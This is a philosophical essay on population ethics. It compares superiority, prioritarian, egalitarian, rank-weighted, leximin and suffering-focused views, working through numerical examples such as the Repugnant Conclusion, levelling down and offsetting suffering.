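Superiority views are easiest to understand within one life. Parfit imagines choosing between a Century of Ecstasy and a Drab Eternity, which lasts for ever but is always barely worth living. If each drab day adds the same small amount of value, the eternity must eventually be worth more. Parfit still thinks the century would be better, and compares this with John Stuart Mill's claim that human pleasures differ in quality from those of a pig. Sidgwick thought that any such comparison of quality must really be a comparison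 of quantity. Parfit answers that this would be true only if the value of all pleasures lay on the same scale.

Parfit's perfectionism is a similar view about populations. On this view, a change that destroys one of the best things in life, such as the best kinds of art or relationships, is a change for the worse even if it brings people a great net benefit. The view concerns the best things in life rather than the best-off people, and Parfit rejects as "morally monstrous" the Elitist View that the condition of the best-off people matters most. If the best things in life were even better in B than in A, and people in B were worse off only because they each had far fewer of them, Parfit would no longer think B worse than A.

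Jesper Ryberg objects that Z can seem repugnant even when it contains the best things. Suppose everyone in Z hears Mozart but also undergoes a serious operation without anaesthetic, so their lives are barely worth living. This Z has lost none of the best things, but it still seems worse than A.

Nebel's *Totalism without Repugnance* (2022) handles this case by building superiority into welfare itself. Each life gets two numbers, one for important goods (perhaps knowledge, virtue and friendship) and one for trivial goods such as mild pleasures. We sum each number separately across lives and compare outcomes by their important goods, using trivial goods only to break ties. A million contented oysters might score (0, 1,000,000), which is less than one flourishing human life at (1, 0). In Ryberg's example, the agony cancels the Mozart on the important dimension, so Z again has less welfare than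 A. This is still a total view, because outcomes with more welfare are better. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by dropping the assumption that welfare is a single real number, since any positive real number, added to itself often enough, exceeds any other.

This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if lives that are barely good in the important ways are already quite good overall. Otherwise a vast population of barely virtuous people could outrank a smaller population of very virtuous ones. Nebel suggests that the important goods may be all-or-nothing, such as having a meaningful life, or may require several valuable things together. Hedonists who think that all pleasures lie on one scale can't use this defence.

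Nebel's *Incommensurability in Population Ethics* (2015) also argues that we should accept or reject the judgements about single lives and about populations together. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted that a long enough oyster-like life would be better than a million years of knowledge, virtue and love. If so, a population of very long-lived oysters would be better than an equal number of excellent human lives. If the oysters then divided like amoebae, there would be far more of them, but each life would be short. Most people wouldn't find it repugnant to call this an improvement. But the short lives are barely worth living, so accepting both steps leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. McTaggart's step seems easier to reject than the second.

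### The spectrum argument

Nebel's simple ordering ranks a single excellent life above any number of mediocre ones, which even Nebel finds too extreme. Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz call this kind of ranking strong superiority. Weak superiority is the more modest claim that some number of excellent lives, say ten billion, is better than any number of mediocre ones.

The modest claim is hard to maintain. Suppose that one excellent life is no better than a million mediocre lives. If any two populations are comparable, the million mediocre lives are at least as good as the excellent one. Suppose the view is also separable, meaning that lives that are the same in both options never affect which option is better. Then two million mediocre lives are at least as good as two excellent ones. Repeating this step shows that ten quadrillion mediocre lives are at least as good as ten billion excellent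 ones, which contradicts weak superiority.

Nebel's way out is to deny that all populations are comparable. Suppose that an advantage of more than 10 units of important goods outweighs any trivial loss, while an advantage of 1 unit outweighs only trivial losses below 100. If the advantage is 1 and the trivial loss is 5,000, neither outcome is better and they aren't equally good. One excellent life then needn't be better than a million mediocre ones, although no number of mediocre lives is ever better than it. (Nebel has since come to doubt that this kind of incomparability is possible.)

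A deeper difficulty is that good things seem to lie on a continuum. Parfit points out that Haydn is not far below Mozart, other music is not far below Haydn, and so on down to muzak. A perfectionist must object when Mozart's music disappears. It would be absurd to wait until the best thing left is a bad performance of Ravel's *Bolero* and then refuse great benefits to the worst-off to save it.

Thornley's *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* sets out the argument in general form. It takes a wonderful life and worsens it in tiny steps, perhaps by adding one second of pain each time, until the life is barely worth living. If at every step enough of the slightly worse lives would be better than any given number of the slightly better ones, then enough lives at the end of the chain would be better than any given number at the start, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.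 To avoid it, a superiority view must deny that this holds at every step. If the view is separable, then at some step no number of lives with one more second of pain is better than even one life without that extra second.

Defenders can reply that a tiny change in what happens may make a large difference to value, for example if it makes a life stop being meaningful. Nebel adds that smooth change doesn't rule out differences in kind. Removing one hair never seems to make someone bald, but some people are bald. This is a good answer to the claim that Mozart and muzak can't differ in kind. It is less good at explaining why one second of pain should matter so much, because there is still a break in value even if its location is vague.

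Denying comparability helps a little, since enough of the slightly worse lives may then be incomparable with the better life instead of worse. But this differs from ordinary incomparability. Thornley compares a job of 40 hours a week with one of 39 hours and 59 minutes. A small rise in the longer job's salary might make the two hard to compare, but a large enough rise would make the longer job better. On a superiority view, no number of the slightly worse lives would be better than the better life.

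Thornley's most interesting reply is that views without superiority have a similar problem. If we add pain one second at a time to a long, turbulent life whose highs just outweigh its lows, the life eventually becomes bad. If all populations are comparable, then at some point in this sequence one life is better than any number of lives with one more second of pain. So the total view also has a break, at the neutral level. But this break seems less troubling than the one in a superiority view. On the total view, the lives on one side of the break add a little value and those on the other side add none or subtract a little. On a superiority view, the lives on both sides are good, yet a billion of the worse lives can't outweigh one of the better ones.

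### Neglect of the badly off

Peak-favouring views can also imply that we should take from people who have little. If two people are at level 5, moving one to 8 and the other to zero lowers the total from 10 to 8. But the score on the convex view rises from 50 to 64 with p = 2, and rises slightly even with p = 1.5. One reply is that the scale may understate how good high levels are for the people who reach them. But correcting the scale would turn the convex view into the total view. Someone who thinks the scale is already right must accept that a smaller gain to the best-off person can outweigh a larger loss to the worst-off.

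A better reply is that a civilisation choosing which lives to create needn't leave anyone badly off. In the fixed-budget example, the best plan on either convex view puts everyone at the same level. The problem arises when people already exist and resources could move between them, or when some people can use resources much better than others. This reply doesn't help the best-life view, which gives no reason to prevent misery in anyone except the person with the best life.

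Budolfson and Spears give a harsher example against superiority views. In one population, a single person has some opera and fine dining, and everyone else has plenty of muzak and potatoes. In another, that person gets one more minute of opera, and everyone else feels nothing but severe intestinal pain their whole lives. If opera is a higher good and the pain is only a lower bad, superiority views imply that the second population is better.

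Parfit agrees that we should reject the "Nietzschean view" that preventing great suffering always matters less than creating or preserving the best things. But when he discusses perfectionism, he assumes that the outcomes contain no such suffering, which leaves the objection unanswered. Nebel's version can do better by counting horrible lives as negative on the important dimension, so that the pain easily outweighs the opera. But if the pain were mild enough to count as trivial, the simple ordering would still rank the population with the extra minute of opera higher, however many people suffered the pain. With Nebel's thresholds, a minute of opera would be too small an advantage to outweigh all that discomfort, so the second population would be neither better nor worse.

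## Giving extra weight to the worse off

Anyone who objects to giving one person a minute of opera if it means pain for everyone else may want to give extra weight to the welfare of the worst off instead. The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a family with two children, one healthy and happy and the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to a suburb where the first child will flourish, or to a city where the second can get special treatment. Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, puts the children's welfare at 25 and 9 in the suburb and at 20 and 10 in the city. The suburb has the higher total, but Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the second child, even though the benefit is smaller.

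Prioritarianism turns this thought into a formula:

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(w_i)$$

Here f is concave, meaning that it rises with welfare but more slowly at higher levels. If f is the square root, raising a life from 1 to 2 adds about 0.41 to the value of the outcome, and raising a life from 8 to 9 adds about 0.17. The levels already measure welfare, so both people gain equally, but prioritarians hold that equal gains can differ in moral value. This is different from the familiar point that money does more good for poor people.

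The choice of f determines how strong the priority is. Choosing the city leaves the healthy child 5 units worse off and the other child only 1 unit better off, so it is better only if a unit around level 10 counts more than five times as much as a unit between 20 and 25. With the square root, it counts only about one and a half times as much, so the suburb comes out better. With −1/w, the city comes out narrowly better, but a unit at level 1 also counts about a hundred times as much as a unit at level 10. So I may be right to help the second child only if a very strong priority is also right.

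### Priority or equality?

An egalitarian might also choose the city, but would do so because the gap between the children would be 10 there instead of 16. To separate the two reasons, Parfit imagines a Divided World, in which half of humanity lives at 100 and half at 200, on opposite sides of an ocean that nobody has crossed. In the alternative, everyone lives at 145. Neither half knows the other exists, so the inequality can't cause envy or give anyone power over anyone else. People who still prefer the equal world may believe that inequality is bad in itself, which Parfit calls telic egalitarianism. Or they may think that a gain of 45 for the worse-off half matters more than a loss of 55 for the better-off half.

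Prioritarians give the second explanation, which doesn't depend on how people compare with one another. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, uses the analogy of mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they climb and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. In the same way, a benefit to someone at level 10 matters more because that person is at level 10, whether or not anyone else is at 80.

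The difference matters when equality comes about through loss. Telic egalitarians think inequality is bad in itself, so they have to say that removing it is always in one way better. This would be true even if we removed the inequality between sighted and blind people by blinding the sighted, which would help nobody. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. Prioritarians avoid it because, on their view, a loss that helps nobody makes the outcome worse and is in no way better.

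Most egalitarians care about welfare as well as equality, so they can say that levelling down is worse overall. Parfit answers that they can be right about this and still be wrong about what counts in favour of an outcome. Some egalitarians also point out that an outcome may be better without being better for anyone, as when wrongdoers get the punishment they deserve. Parfit allows for this, since the levelling down objection assumes only that everyone being blind would not be better in any way. He concludes that the objection has considerable force but isn't decisive.

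Another way to avoid the objection is to oppose inequality only where somebody has acted unjustly, which Parfit calls deontic egalitarianism. But this view can't explain why the Divided World would be worse than the equal one, since nobody in the Divided World has wronged anybody. So it isn't much help in ranking whole outcomes.

### Measuring spread

An egalitarian who wants a formula can take the average and subtract a penalty for spread. Variance, an obvious penalty, is a poor one because it can lower the score when one person gains and nobody loses. Two lives at level 1 have a mean of 1 and a variance of zero. If one of them rises to 5, the mean becomes 3 and the variance becomes 4. With a penalty of 1 for each unit of variance, the score falls from 1 to −1. Pushing the better-off person back down to 1 would count as an improvement overall, whereas Parfit's egalitarians need only call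 it better in one respect.

With a smaller penalty, the same problem appears at larger gaps. At a penalty of 0.1, further gains to the better-off person lower the score once the gap between the two lives exceeds 10. The result also depends on the unit of measurement, because variance is in squared units. On a scale with units ten times as large, the same two lives would start at 0.1 and one would rise to 0.5. With a penalty of 1, the score would rise from 0.1 to 0.26.

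The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality, works better. Pick two people at random, allowing the same person to come up twice, and find the average gap between them. The Gini coefficient is this average gap divided by twice the mean. For lives at 1 and 5, the average gap is 2 and the mean is 3, so the coefficient is one third. Multiplying the mean by one minus the coefficient gives

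$$\bar{w}\,(1 - G) = 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$$

which is higher than the score of 1 when both lives were at 1. The coefficient is undefined when the mean is zero, as with lives at −5 and 5, but the same score can be calculated as the mean minus half the average gap. For these two lives it is −2.5.

Even this kind of penalty can be too large. If we subtract more than half the average gap from the mean, then in a large enough population a gain to the best-off person lowers the score. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* therefore subtracts less than half the average gap in its own version of the formula.

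### Weighting people by rank

For two people, the Gini score gives a weight of three quarters to the worse-off life and one quarter to the better-off one. It belongs to a family of rank-weighted formulas. List the lives from worst-off to best-off, so that w₍₁₎ is the lowest level, and give each place in the list a weight:

$$V = \sum_{r=1}^{n} a_r\, w_{(r)}, \qquad a_1 \ge a_2 \ge \dots \ge a_n > 0$$

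Buchak, in *Relative Priority*, gives an example with three people, Bob at 100, Ann at 200 and Cecil at 300. With weights of 5, 3 and 1, the score is 1,400. If all three were at 200, the total welfare would be the same, but the score would be 1,800. (Odd-numbered weights like these, rescaled to sum to one, produce the Gini score.)

Philosophers have usually treated rank-weighting as a form of egalitarianism. Buchak argues that it can rest on a different idea, that how well a society is doing depends more on how its worse-off members fare. Similarly, the strength of a chain depends more on its weakest link, though each link is as strong as it would be on its own and variation between links isn't a defect in itself. Bob's welfare is 100 whatever Ann and Cecil have, and his low rank only makes it count for more. Since every weight is positive, blinding the sighted would not be better in any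 respect on this view either.

Any rank-weighted average can be rewritten as a plain average minus a penalty for inequality, so a critic could reply that the two views differ only in name. Buchak accepts that the rankings match but thinks the reasons behind them still matter, because an objection to one set of reasons may not apply to the other. For a fixed population, this difference in reasons can't affect which outcome anyone should choose. But *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* notes that the two kinds of formula can rank outcomes differently when the number of people varies.

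One of Buchak's complaints about ordinary prioritarianism is that its rankings depend on where zero is, even for a fixed population. If we add up the square roots of wellbeing, lives at 1 and 9 are worse than two lives at 4.2. But if everyone turns out to be 5 units better off than we thought, lives at 6 and 14 are better than two lives at 9.2. A rank-weighted view would order the two pairs the same way in both cases.

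Another complaint is that prioritarianism can favour the option that is worse for a person even when no one else's wellbeing is at stake. Suppose Ann can have a wellbeing level of 200 for certain or an even chance of 100 or 300, with a tiny bonus for taking the gamble. On the usual theory of prudence, the gamble is slightly better for her. Suppose also that levels of 100, 200 and 300 have moral values of 100, 190 and 250. A prioritarian stranger who cares only about Ann's good and maximises expected moral value would still choose the certain 200 for her, because its moral value is 190 and the gamble's expected moral value is only about 175.

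Parfit defends a similar choice involving two people. Either Tom is at 10 and Ted at 80 or the reverse, and we don't know which. We can raise the badly-off one by 10 or the well-off one by 11. Helping the badly-off one gives each of them a smaller expected benefit, 5 instead of 5.5, but Parfit thinks we should do it anyway, because whoever is really at 10 would be worse off under the other choice. This seems right for Tom and Ted but is less convincing for Ann, since no one else's interests conflict with hers.

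Fleurbaey and Zuber (2015), in *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism*, propose a way to avoid the problem. They convert each possible outcome into an equally-distributed equivalent, the level that would be just as good if everyone had it. For lives at 1 and 9, the average square root is 2, so the equivalent is 4. They then take the expected value of these equivalents, or a rescaled version of it that can depend on population size. In the simplest case, with population size fixed, one life at 9 and one at 1 for certain score 4. A coin toss that puts both people at 9 or both at 1 scores 5, the same as two lives at 5 for certain. The formula therefore penalises spread but not risk, whereas the expected sum of square roots penalises both equally. When Ann is alone, her equivalent is her own welfare, so the stranger agrees with her.

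Both rank-weighting and the equally-distributed equivalent give up separability. Suppose Ann is the worst off, Cecil is in the middle and Bob is the best off. In Buchak's formula, a unit of wellbeing for Ann counts five times as much as a unit for Bob. If Cecil becomes better off than Bob, Ann's unit counts only five thirds as much as Bob's, although nothing has changed for Ann or Bob. Over all of history, such comparisons could depend on how Inca peasants fared, much as they depend on the ancient Egyptians under the average view.

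### Maximin, leximin and the views between

Maximin ranks outcomes only by the wellbeing of their worst-off life. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off lives, so it ranks an outcome with lives at 2, 4 and 5 above one with lives at 2, 3 and 9, while maximin ranks the two equally.

John Rawls is the philosopher most closely associated with maximin, but his difference principle is much narrower. It requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls applied it to the main institutions of a society, such as its constitution and economy, and measured advantage in primary goods, things like income and wealth that people need whatever their plans. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that Rawls's case from reciprocity starts from an equal division of income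 and wealth. The question is then whether departing from equality would benefit everyone. None of this requires ranking whole populations, including past and alien ones, by the welfare of their least happy member.

The difference principle is also not a rule of extreme caution, even though one of Rawls's arguments has people choose principles behind a veil of ignorance. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls the standard of fairness and the rule for choosing under uncertainty "two very different things". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, he later said that the rule for choosing under uncertainty can't justify the difference principle on its own.

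Maximin has an obvious drawback as a ranking of outcomes. Suppose every generation will fare equally well unless the present one makes a small sacrifice that would benefit all later ones. Leximin rules out the sacrifice, however many generations would gain, because the present generation would become the worst-off. Prioritarianism approves it if there are enough later generations. *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* (Asheim and Zuber 2018) uses two labels for these extremes from the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden. Leximin involves a "tyranny of non-aggregation", since a small gain to one worst-off person can justify great losses to any number of others. Prioritarianism involves a "tyranny of aggregation". For example, if we rank outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's wellbeing, raising about 600 people from 9 to 9.01 outweighs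 one person's fall from 1 to 0.

Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, propose a compromise in which weights shrink by a constant factor with each step up the ranking:

$$V = \sum_{r=1}^{n} \beta^{r}\left[u(w_{(r)}) - u(k)\right], \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Here k is a critical level and u is an increasing function, which may itself be concave. As β approaches 1, the ranking approaches a critical-level sum, and as β approaches 0, it approaches leximin. The examples below use u(w) = w.

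### What each view would build

In the fixed-budget example, square-root prioritarianism gets √w/(1 + w²) of value from each unit of resources. This is the convex formula with an exponent of one half, so the best level is

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{1/2}{2 - 1/2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58$$

Each life takes four thirds of a unit, so the budget supports 0.75R lives. The total view favours R/2 lives at level 1. A view meant to favour the badly off therefore favours a population 50% larger than the total view does, in which everyone has a lower level of wellbeing.

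This happens because the formula gives the same value to creating a life at 0.58 as to raising an existing person from neutral to 0.58. The first units of welfare in a life count the most, and every new life adds more of them. With any strictly concave f that is zero at the neutral level, value per unit of welfare falls as a life improves, so the best level must be below the total view's. For example, the function 1 − e^(−w), which unlike the square root is also defined for lives below zero, gives a best level of about 0.72.

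The Repugnant Conclusion also becomes easier to reach. With the square root, just over 100 billion lives at level 0.1 outweigh ten billion at level 10. On the total view, it would take just over a trillion.

A critical level has the opposite effect. If each life counts as √w − √k, with k = 1, the best level rises to about 2.09 and the budget supports about 0.19R lives. These lives are better than those on the total view, but more numerous and worse than the lives at 2.41 that are best on the critical-level view without priority. With priority, the critical level has to be about 5.6, rather than 4.95, for the best level to reach the cap. The case for priority doesn't settle where to set k, because subtracting √k from everyone's value doesn't change how distributions rank when the population is fixed.

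Prioritarians could avoid the bias towards poorer lives by multiplying the equally-distributed equivalent by the number of people. For any fixed population this gives the same ranking as the sum of square roots, but its best plan is R/2 lives at level 1. So prioritarians can give priority to the worse off among people who will exist anyway without preferring to create more badly off people. The Gini score also has no penalty when everyone is at the same level, so multiplying it by population size gives the total view's plan, and leaving it as an average gives the average view's. Buchak doesn't say which extension is right.

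Maximin gives its highest score to any population in which everyone is at 10, whether it contains one life or R/101. Outside the example, it ranks a population of one person at level 5 above a population with a billion people at 10 and one at 4. Adding a million lives at −9 also doesn't lower its score if somebody is already at −10.

Leximin needs a further rule for comparing populations of different sizes, and the two that Asheim and Zuber discuss can favour opposite ends of the welfare scale. The rule Arrhenius suggested compares the two lists of lives from the worst off upwards. If the lists are tied when the shorter one runs out, extra lives above the critical level make the longer one better. With a critical level below 10, this rule favours R/101 lives at 10, though it agrees with maximin about the one person at 5. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson instead fill out the shorter list with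 imaginary lives at the critical level. If everyone in both populations is above that level, the imaginary lives are the worst off, so the larger population always ranks higher. With a critical level of zero, the best plan is almost R lives barely above neutral.

With β = 0.99 and a critical level of zero, Asheim and Zuber's formula favours lives at a wellbeing level of 10 once the budget can support more than about 125 of them.

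| View | Best welfare level | Number of lives | Share of the greatest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian, square root | about 0.58 | 0.75R | about 87% |
| Prioritarian, square root, k = 1 | about 2.09 | about 0.19R | about 78% |
| Gini score times population | 1 | R/2 | 100% |
| Maximin | 10 | anything from 1 to R/101 | at most about 20% |
| Leximin, Arrhenius's version, k below 10 | 10 | R/101 | about 20% |
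| Leximin with imaginary lives, k = 0 | just above 0 | almost R | almost none, if R is large |
| Geometric rank weights, β = 0.99, k = 0 | 10 | R/101, if R is large | about 20% |

### Very large populations

Suppose one person in the Middle Ages lived at −50, and nobody in any future we could bring about would be worse off. Maximin then ranks all those futures as equally good, whether they contain a trillion excellent lives or a trillion at −49. A life that bad on a planet we can never reach would have the same effect. Leximin can still rank these futures differently, because the medieval life is the same in all of them and the next-worst lives are then compared.

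In large populations, geometric rank weights behave much like leximin. With β = 0.99, the life ranked 1,000th from the bottom counts only 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.00004, times as much as the worst-off life. In a world of 8 billion people, the thousand worst-off would carry more than 99.99% of the weight. If β is closer to 1, the same thing happens at a larger population. Asheim and Zuber show that, for any β, the formula ranks two populations as leximin does once both have been copied enough times. With β = 0.99, for example, one life at 1 and one at 4 are better than two lives at 2, but 70 lives at 1 and 70 at 4 are worse than 140 lives at 2.

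The shrinking weights do solve some problems. With β = 0.99, they never add up to more than 99, however many people there are. If the critical level is zero, any number of lives at 0.1 is therefore worth less than 9.9, the value of a single life at 10, so the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow. The Very Sadistic Conclusion doesn't follow either, because with a critical level of 1, a thousand people at −10 score about −1,089, while no number of lives at 0.5 can score below −49.5. But the same limit applies to misery, so a million people at −10 are only about 0.004% worse than a thousand. That seems to me a serious drawback of avoiding the other two conclusions this way.

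*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* raises a different objection, which it calls the Snobbish Conclusion. Suppose 1,500 people live at level 100 and the critical level is zero. Adding one person at 99.9 pushes everyone else up a rank, which reduces their weights and lowers the score by about 0.1. Adding even infinitely many people at level 1,000 afterwards would raise it by no more than about 0.03. The paper calls this "crazy", and it is hard to disagree, since adding the person at 99.9 barely lowers average welfare and barely raises inequality.

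Reversing the order of the weights would avoid this. Greaves describes a formula by Theodore Sider in which the best-off good life gets the most weight and each one below it gets less. Adding a good life then never makes things worse, and the Repugnant Conclusion still doesn't follow. But if Jim is at 100 and Bob at 20, moving both to 60, or even very slightly above it, makes the outcome worse. Sider presented the formula only to show that a view could avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without ever counting an added good life as making things worse. Erik Carlson later proved that some such trade-off is unavoidable. If adding good lives never makes things worse, and an equal population is always better than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average, then something close to the Repugnant Conclusion follows.

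Weights based on shares of the population don't approach leximin as the population grows. Under the Gini score, the 1,000th-worst life among a billion counts 99.9999% as much as the worst. Copying everyone leaves the ranking of distributions unchanged, and some penalties for inequality come to resemble a prioritarian sum when the choice leaves most of the population unaffected. But each person's share becomes tiny in a large population, so a trivial gain to enough well-off people can again outweigh a terrible loss to one badly off person. Asheim and Zuber prove that, given some standard conditions, no ranking that is unaffected by copying can avoid both tyrannies. Anyone who rejects both must therefore accept that copying everyone can change which distribution is better.

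## Putting the prevention of suffering first

A life of torture seems the hardest loss to make up for with trivial gains to a great many well-off people. Karl Popper thought that pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure, "and especially not one man's pain by another ...". Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013) traces negative utilitarianism, the theory that we should minimise suffering, mainly to this remark. Negative utilitarianism belongs to a wider family of suffering-focused views, which give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness.

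These views are easy to confuse with priority for the worse off, because people who are suffering are usually badly off as well. To tell them apart, Ord suggests asking whether you would rather spare a very happy and fortunate person some minor pain or give a little happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who would rather help the wretched person cares, at least in part, about who is worse off and not about suffering as such.

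Ord sorts negative utilitarian views by how much happiness counts:

- On the absolute view, only suffering counts.
- On the lexical view, happiness counts too, but no amount of it outweighs any suffering, however slight.
- On the lexical threshold view, happiness can outweigh minor suffering, but some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it.
- On the weighted view, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but suffering counts for more.

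Ord wrote that no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Vinding's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022) lists academics who have defended each type of negative utilitarianism or something close to it. Many others accept an asymmetry between suffering and happiness but reject utilitarianism. Fricke's *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* (2002) examines several ways of giving pain priority over pleasure and finds none a satisfactory basis for a theory of benevolence.

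### Does happiness count at all?

Ord argues against the absolute view by imagining a joyful utopia without suffering. Something threatens to remove almost all of its happiness, leaving the inhabitants with only muzak and potatoes, but still no suffering. On the absolute view, the two outcomes are equally good. On the lexical view, happiness breaks ties, so the utopia is better. But if one inhabitant of the utopia is going to prick a thumb on a rose thorn, the lexical view ranks the world of muzak and potatoes higher, even though the smell of the rose makes up for the pain.

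Vinding replies that words like "threat" suggest disappointment, which the example is supposed to exclude, and proposes that we instead imagine creating one of two worlds from nothing, one full of bliss and one whose inhabitants are perfectly untroubled and miss nothing. Choosing the untroubled world is then less obviously a mistake. This is a fair correction, but it only weakens the intuition that the blissful world is better and gives no reason to think the two are equally good. As for the thorn, Vinding argues that the moment of pain has a victim, whom pleasure at another moment doesn't help. Most people think a later pleasure can make up for an earlier pain in the same life, so accepting this reply means giving up much more than the idea that one person's pleasure can cancel out another's pain.

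In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) defends the absolute view by denying that there is any positive wellbeing for it to ignore. Even at moments of major accomplishment, Knutsson has felt mainly relief, sometimes with excitement about the future, but nothing better than neutral. For Knutsson, calling a spa visit pleasant would just mean that it involved less discomfort than usual. Knutsson doesn't rely on the claim that people who report positive experiences are mistaken, and suspects that the disagreement is about how we choose to label experiences.

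If Knutsson is right, zero is the top of the welfare scale. No life in the fixed-budget example could then be better than neutral, so even the total view would give no reason to create anyone. The dispute would be about which lives are worth living rather than how to add up their welfare. Introspection seems unlikely to settle this, since people who examine their own experiences give opposite reports.

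### Weighting suffering more heavily

Ord doubts that the weighted view is coherent. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, both must be measured in a common unit. Moral importance can't be the unit, because a unit of suffering would then matter as much as a unit of happiness. If the unit is contribution to a person's wellbeing, the weighted view implies that some trades that benefit everyone make the outcome worse. Suppose each person could accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. Everyone would be better off by 5, but with suffering weighted by ten, the outcome would count as worse by 40 per person.

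Vinding proposes felt intensity as the unit. A pain may do someone more harm than an equally intense pleasure does good, in which case the trade might not benefit anybody. This makes the weighted view coherent, but it does so by moving the weight into the welfare scale. The result is the total view with lower numbers for bad experiences. Anyone who adds a further weight, after the scale already reflects how bad suffering is for the sufferer, must still say that some outcomes are worse even though they are better for everyone. (What people will accept in exchange for pain is a separate and partly empirical question.)

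### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a lexical threshold view from two premises that many people find plausible:

- Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
- However many wonderful lives we add to a population, the outcome gets worse if we also add enough lives that are only just not worth living.

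The argument also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that the ranking is separable. Given these assumptions, copying both sides of the comparison, as in the argument against weak superiority, shows that even one tortured life must be worse than any number of mildly bad ones. Since enough mildly bad lives can outweigh any number of wonderful ones, one tortured life must also outweigh any number of wonderful lives.

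Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion. The total view avoids it by rejecting the premise about torture, and so implies that enough barely negative lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. Nebel's view gives each life one number for important goods and another for trivial ones. It avoids the conclusion by denying that mildly bad lives can always outweigh wonderful ones. Giving up comparability helps less, because some number of tortured lives would still outweigh any amount of bliss. If that number is ten billion and the future contains 10²⁸ people, an estimate Mogensen cites, then one tortured life in every billion billion would be enough to outweigh all the bliss in that future.

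Some people find the threshold view plausible because of Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one neglected child. Many readers sympathise with the few citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks these readers may be responding to the wrongness of using a child this way, which needn't tell us how to rank outcomes. He doesn't have the same reaction to a case where the child lives far away and the city's happiness doesn't depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would somehow destroy it.

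*Utilitarians Should Accept that Some Suffering Cannot be "Offset"* (Bergman, 2025) avoids this problem with a thought experiment. A perfectly rational and self-interested being is going to live through every life in an outcome. Would it accept 70 years of the worst possible torture if it could then have as much happiness as it liked? Bergman would refuse and expects that an ideally rational version of Bergman would too. One commenter on the essay pointed out that 10¹⁰ years of bliss and 10¹⁰⁰ years of bliss feel about the same when we imagine them. Someone who refuses both offers with equal confidence may therefore be failing to grasp the numbers.

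Bergman also argues that utilitarianism doesn't require that enough happiness could outweigh any harm. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that real numbers can represent an agent's preferences, but only if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. One of these is continuity, which requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A person who refuses every gamble involving torture violates continuity, but their preferences can still be consistent. Bergman's argument seems right, though it shows only that a threshold view is coherent.

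Ord objects that such a view requires a strange jump. Imagine a series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, with barely detectable differences between neighbours. If each pain is only finitely many times worse than the next one down, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness could outweigh the agony. A threshold view can avoid this conclusion by making one pain infinitely worse than another that feels almost the same, or by putting a similar jump between two numbers of pinpricks or two amounts of happiness.

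Vinding replies that Ord has assumed the point in dispute, that real numbers can represent how bad each pain is. A threshold view need only hold that some suffering is worse than any amount of certain other things, not that it is infinitely worse. But Ord's argument works without real numbers. Suppose that, at every step, it is worse for enough people to suffer the slightly milder pain than for one person to suffer the stronger pain. On a separable view, chaining the steps implies that enough pinpricks are worse than agony, just as Thornley's chain of good lives led to the Repugnant Conclusion. A defender of thresholds must therefore deny that the milder pain can be worse in this way at some step, perhaps by saying that the two pains are incomparable.

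Accepting every step also leads to a conclusion that many people find at least as hard to believe as a jump between neighbouring pains. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson*, Vinding points out that views without lexical priority, including negative utilitarian ones, imply that a century of torture is better than enough minor pains.

Bergman tries to make the jump less abrupt by suggesting that the amount of happiness needed to offset a pain might grow without limit as the pain approaches the threshold. Pains just below the threshold would then require more happy lives than anyone could write down. A commenter, EJT, asked about a fire just hot enough to cause suffering that happiness can't outweigh. On Bergman's view, we should make the fire very slightly cooler for one person even if we could instead extend the lives of an enormous number of people who would otherwise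 die early. Bergman conceded that if the hotter fire feels only slightly worse, the example "more or less disproves" the claim that some suffering can't be offset, and became less confident in that claim.

Thresholds also make tiny probabilities matter enormously. Bergman accepts that we ought to pursue any reduction in the chance of extreme suffering, however small, but isn't sure whether a nanosecond of agony would cross the threshold. EJT points out that, on this view, even someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream should first work out which flavour leads to less expected extreme suffering. Giving suffering a huge but finite weight would avoid these difficulties and support nearly the same priorities in most real choices.

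### The asymmetry about creating lives

A milder view, the procreation asymmetry, applies only to creating lives. On this view, adding a life that isn't worth living makes the outcome worse, but adding one that is makes it neither better nor worse. This seems to favour extinction, because any large future will contain some miserable people and the happiness of the others wouldn't count in its favour.

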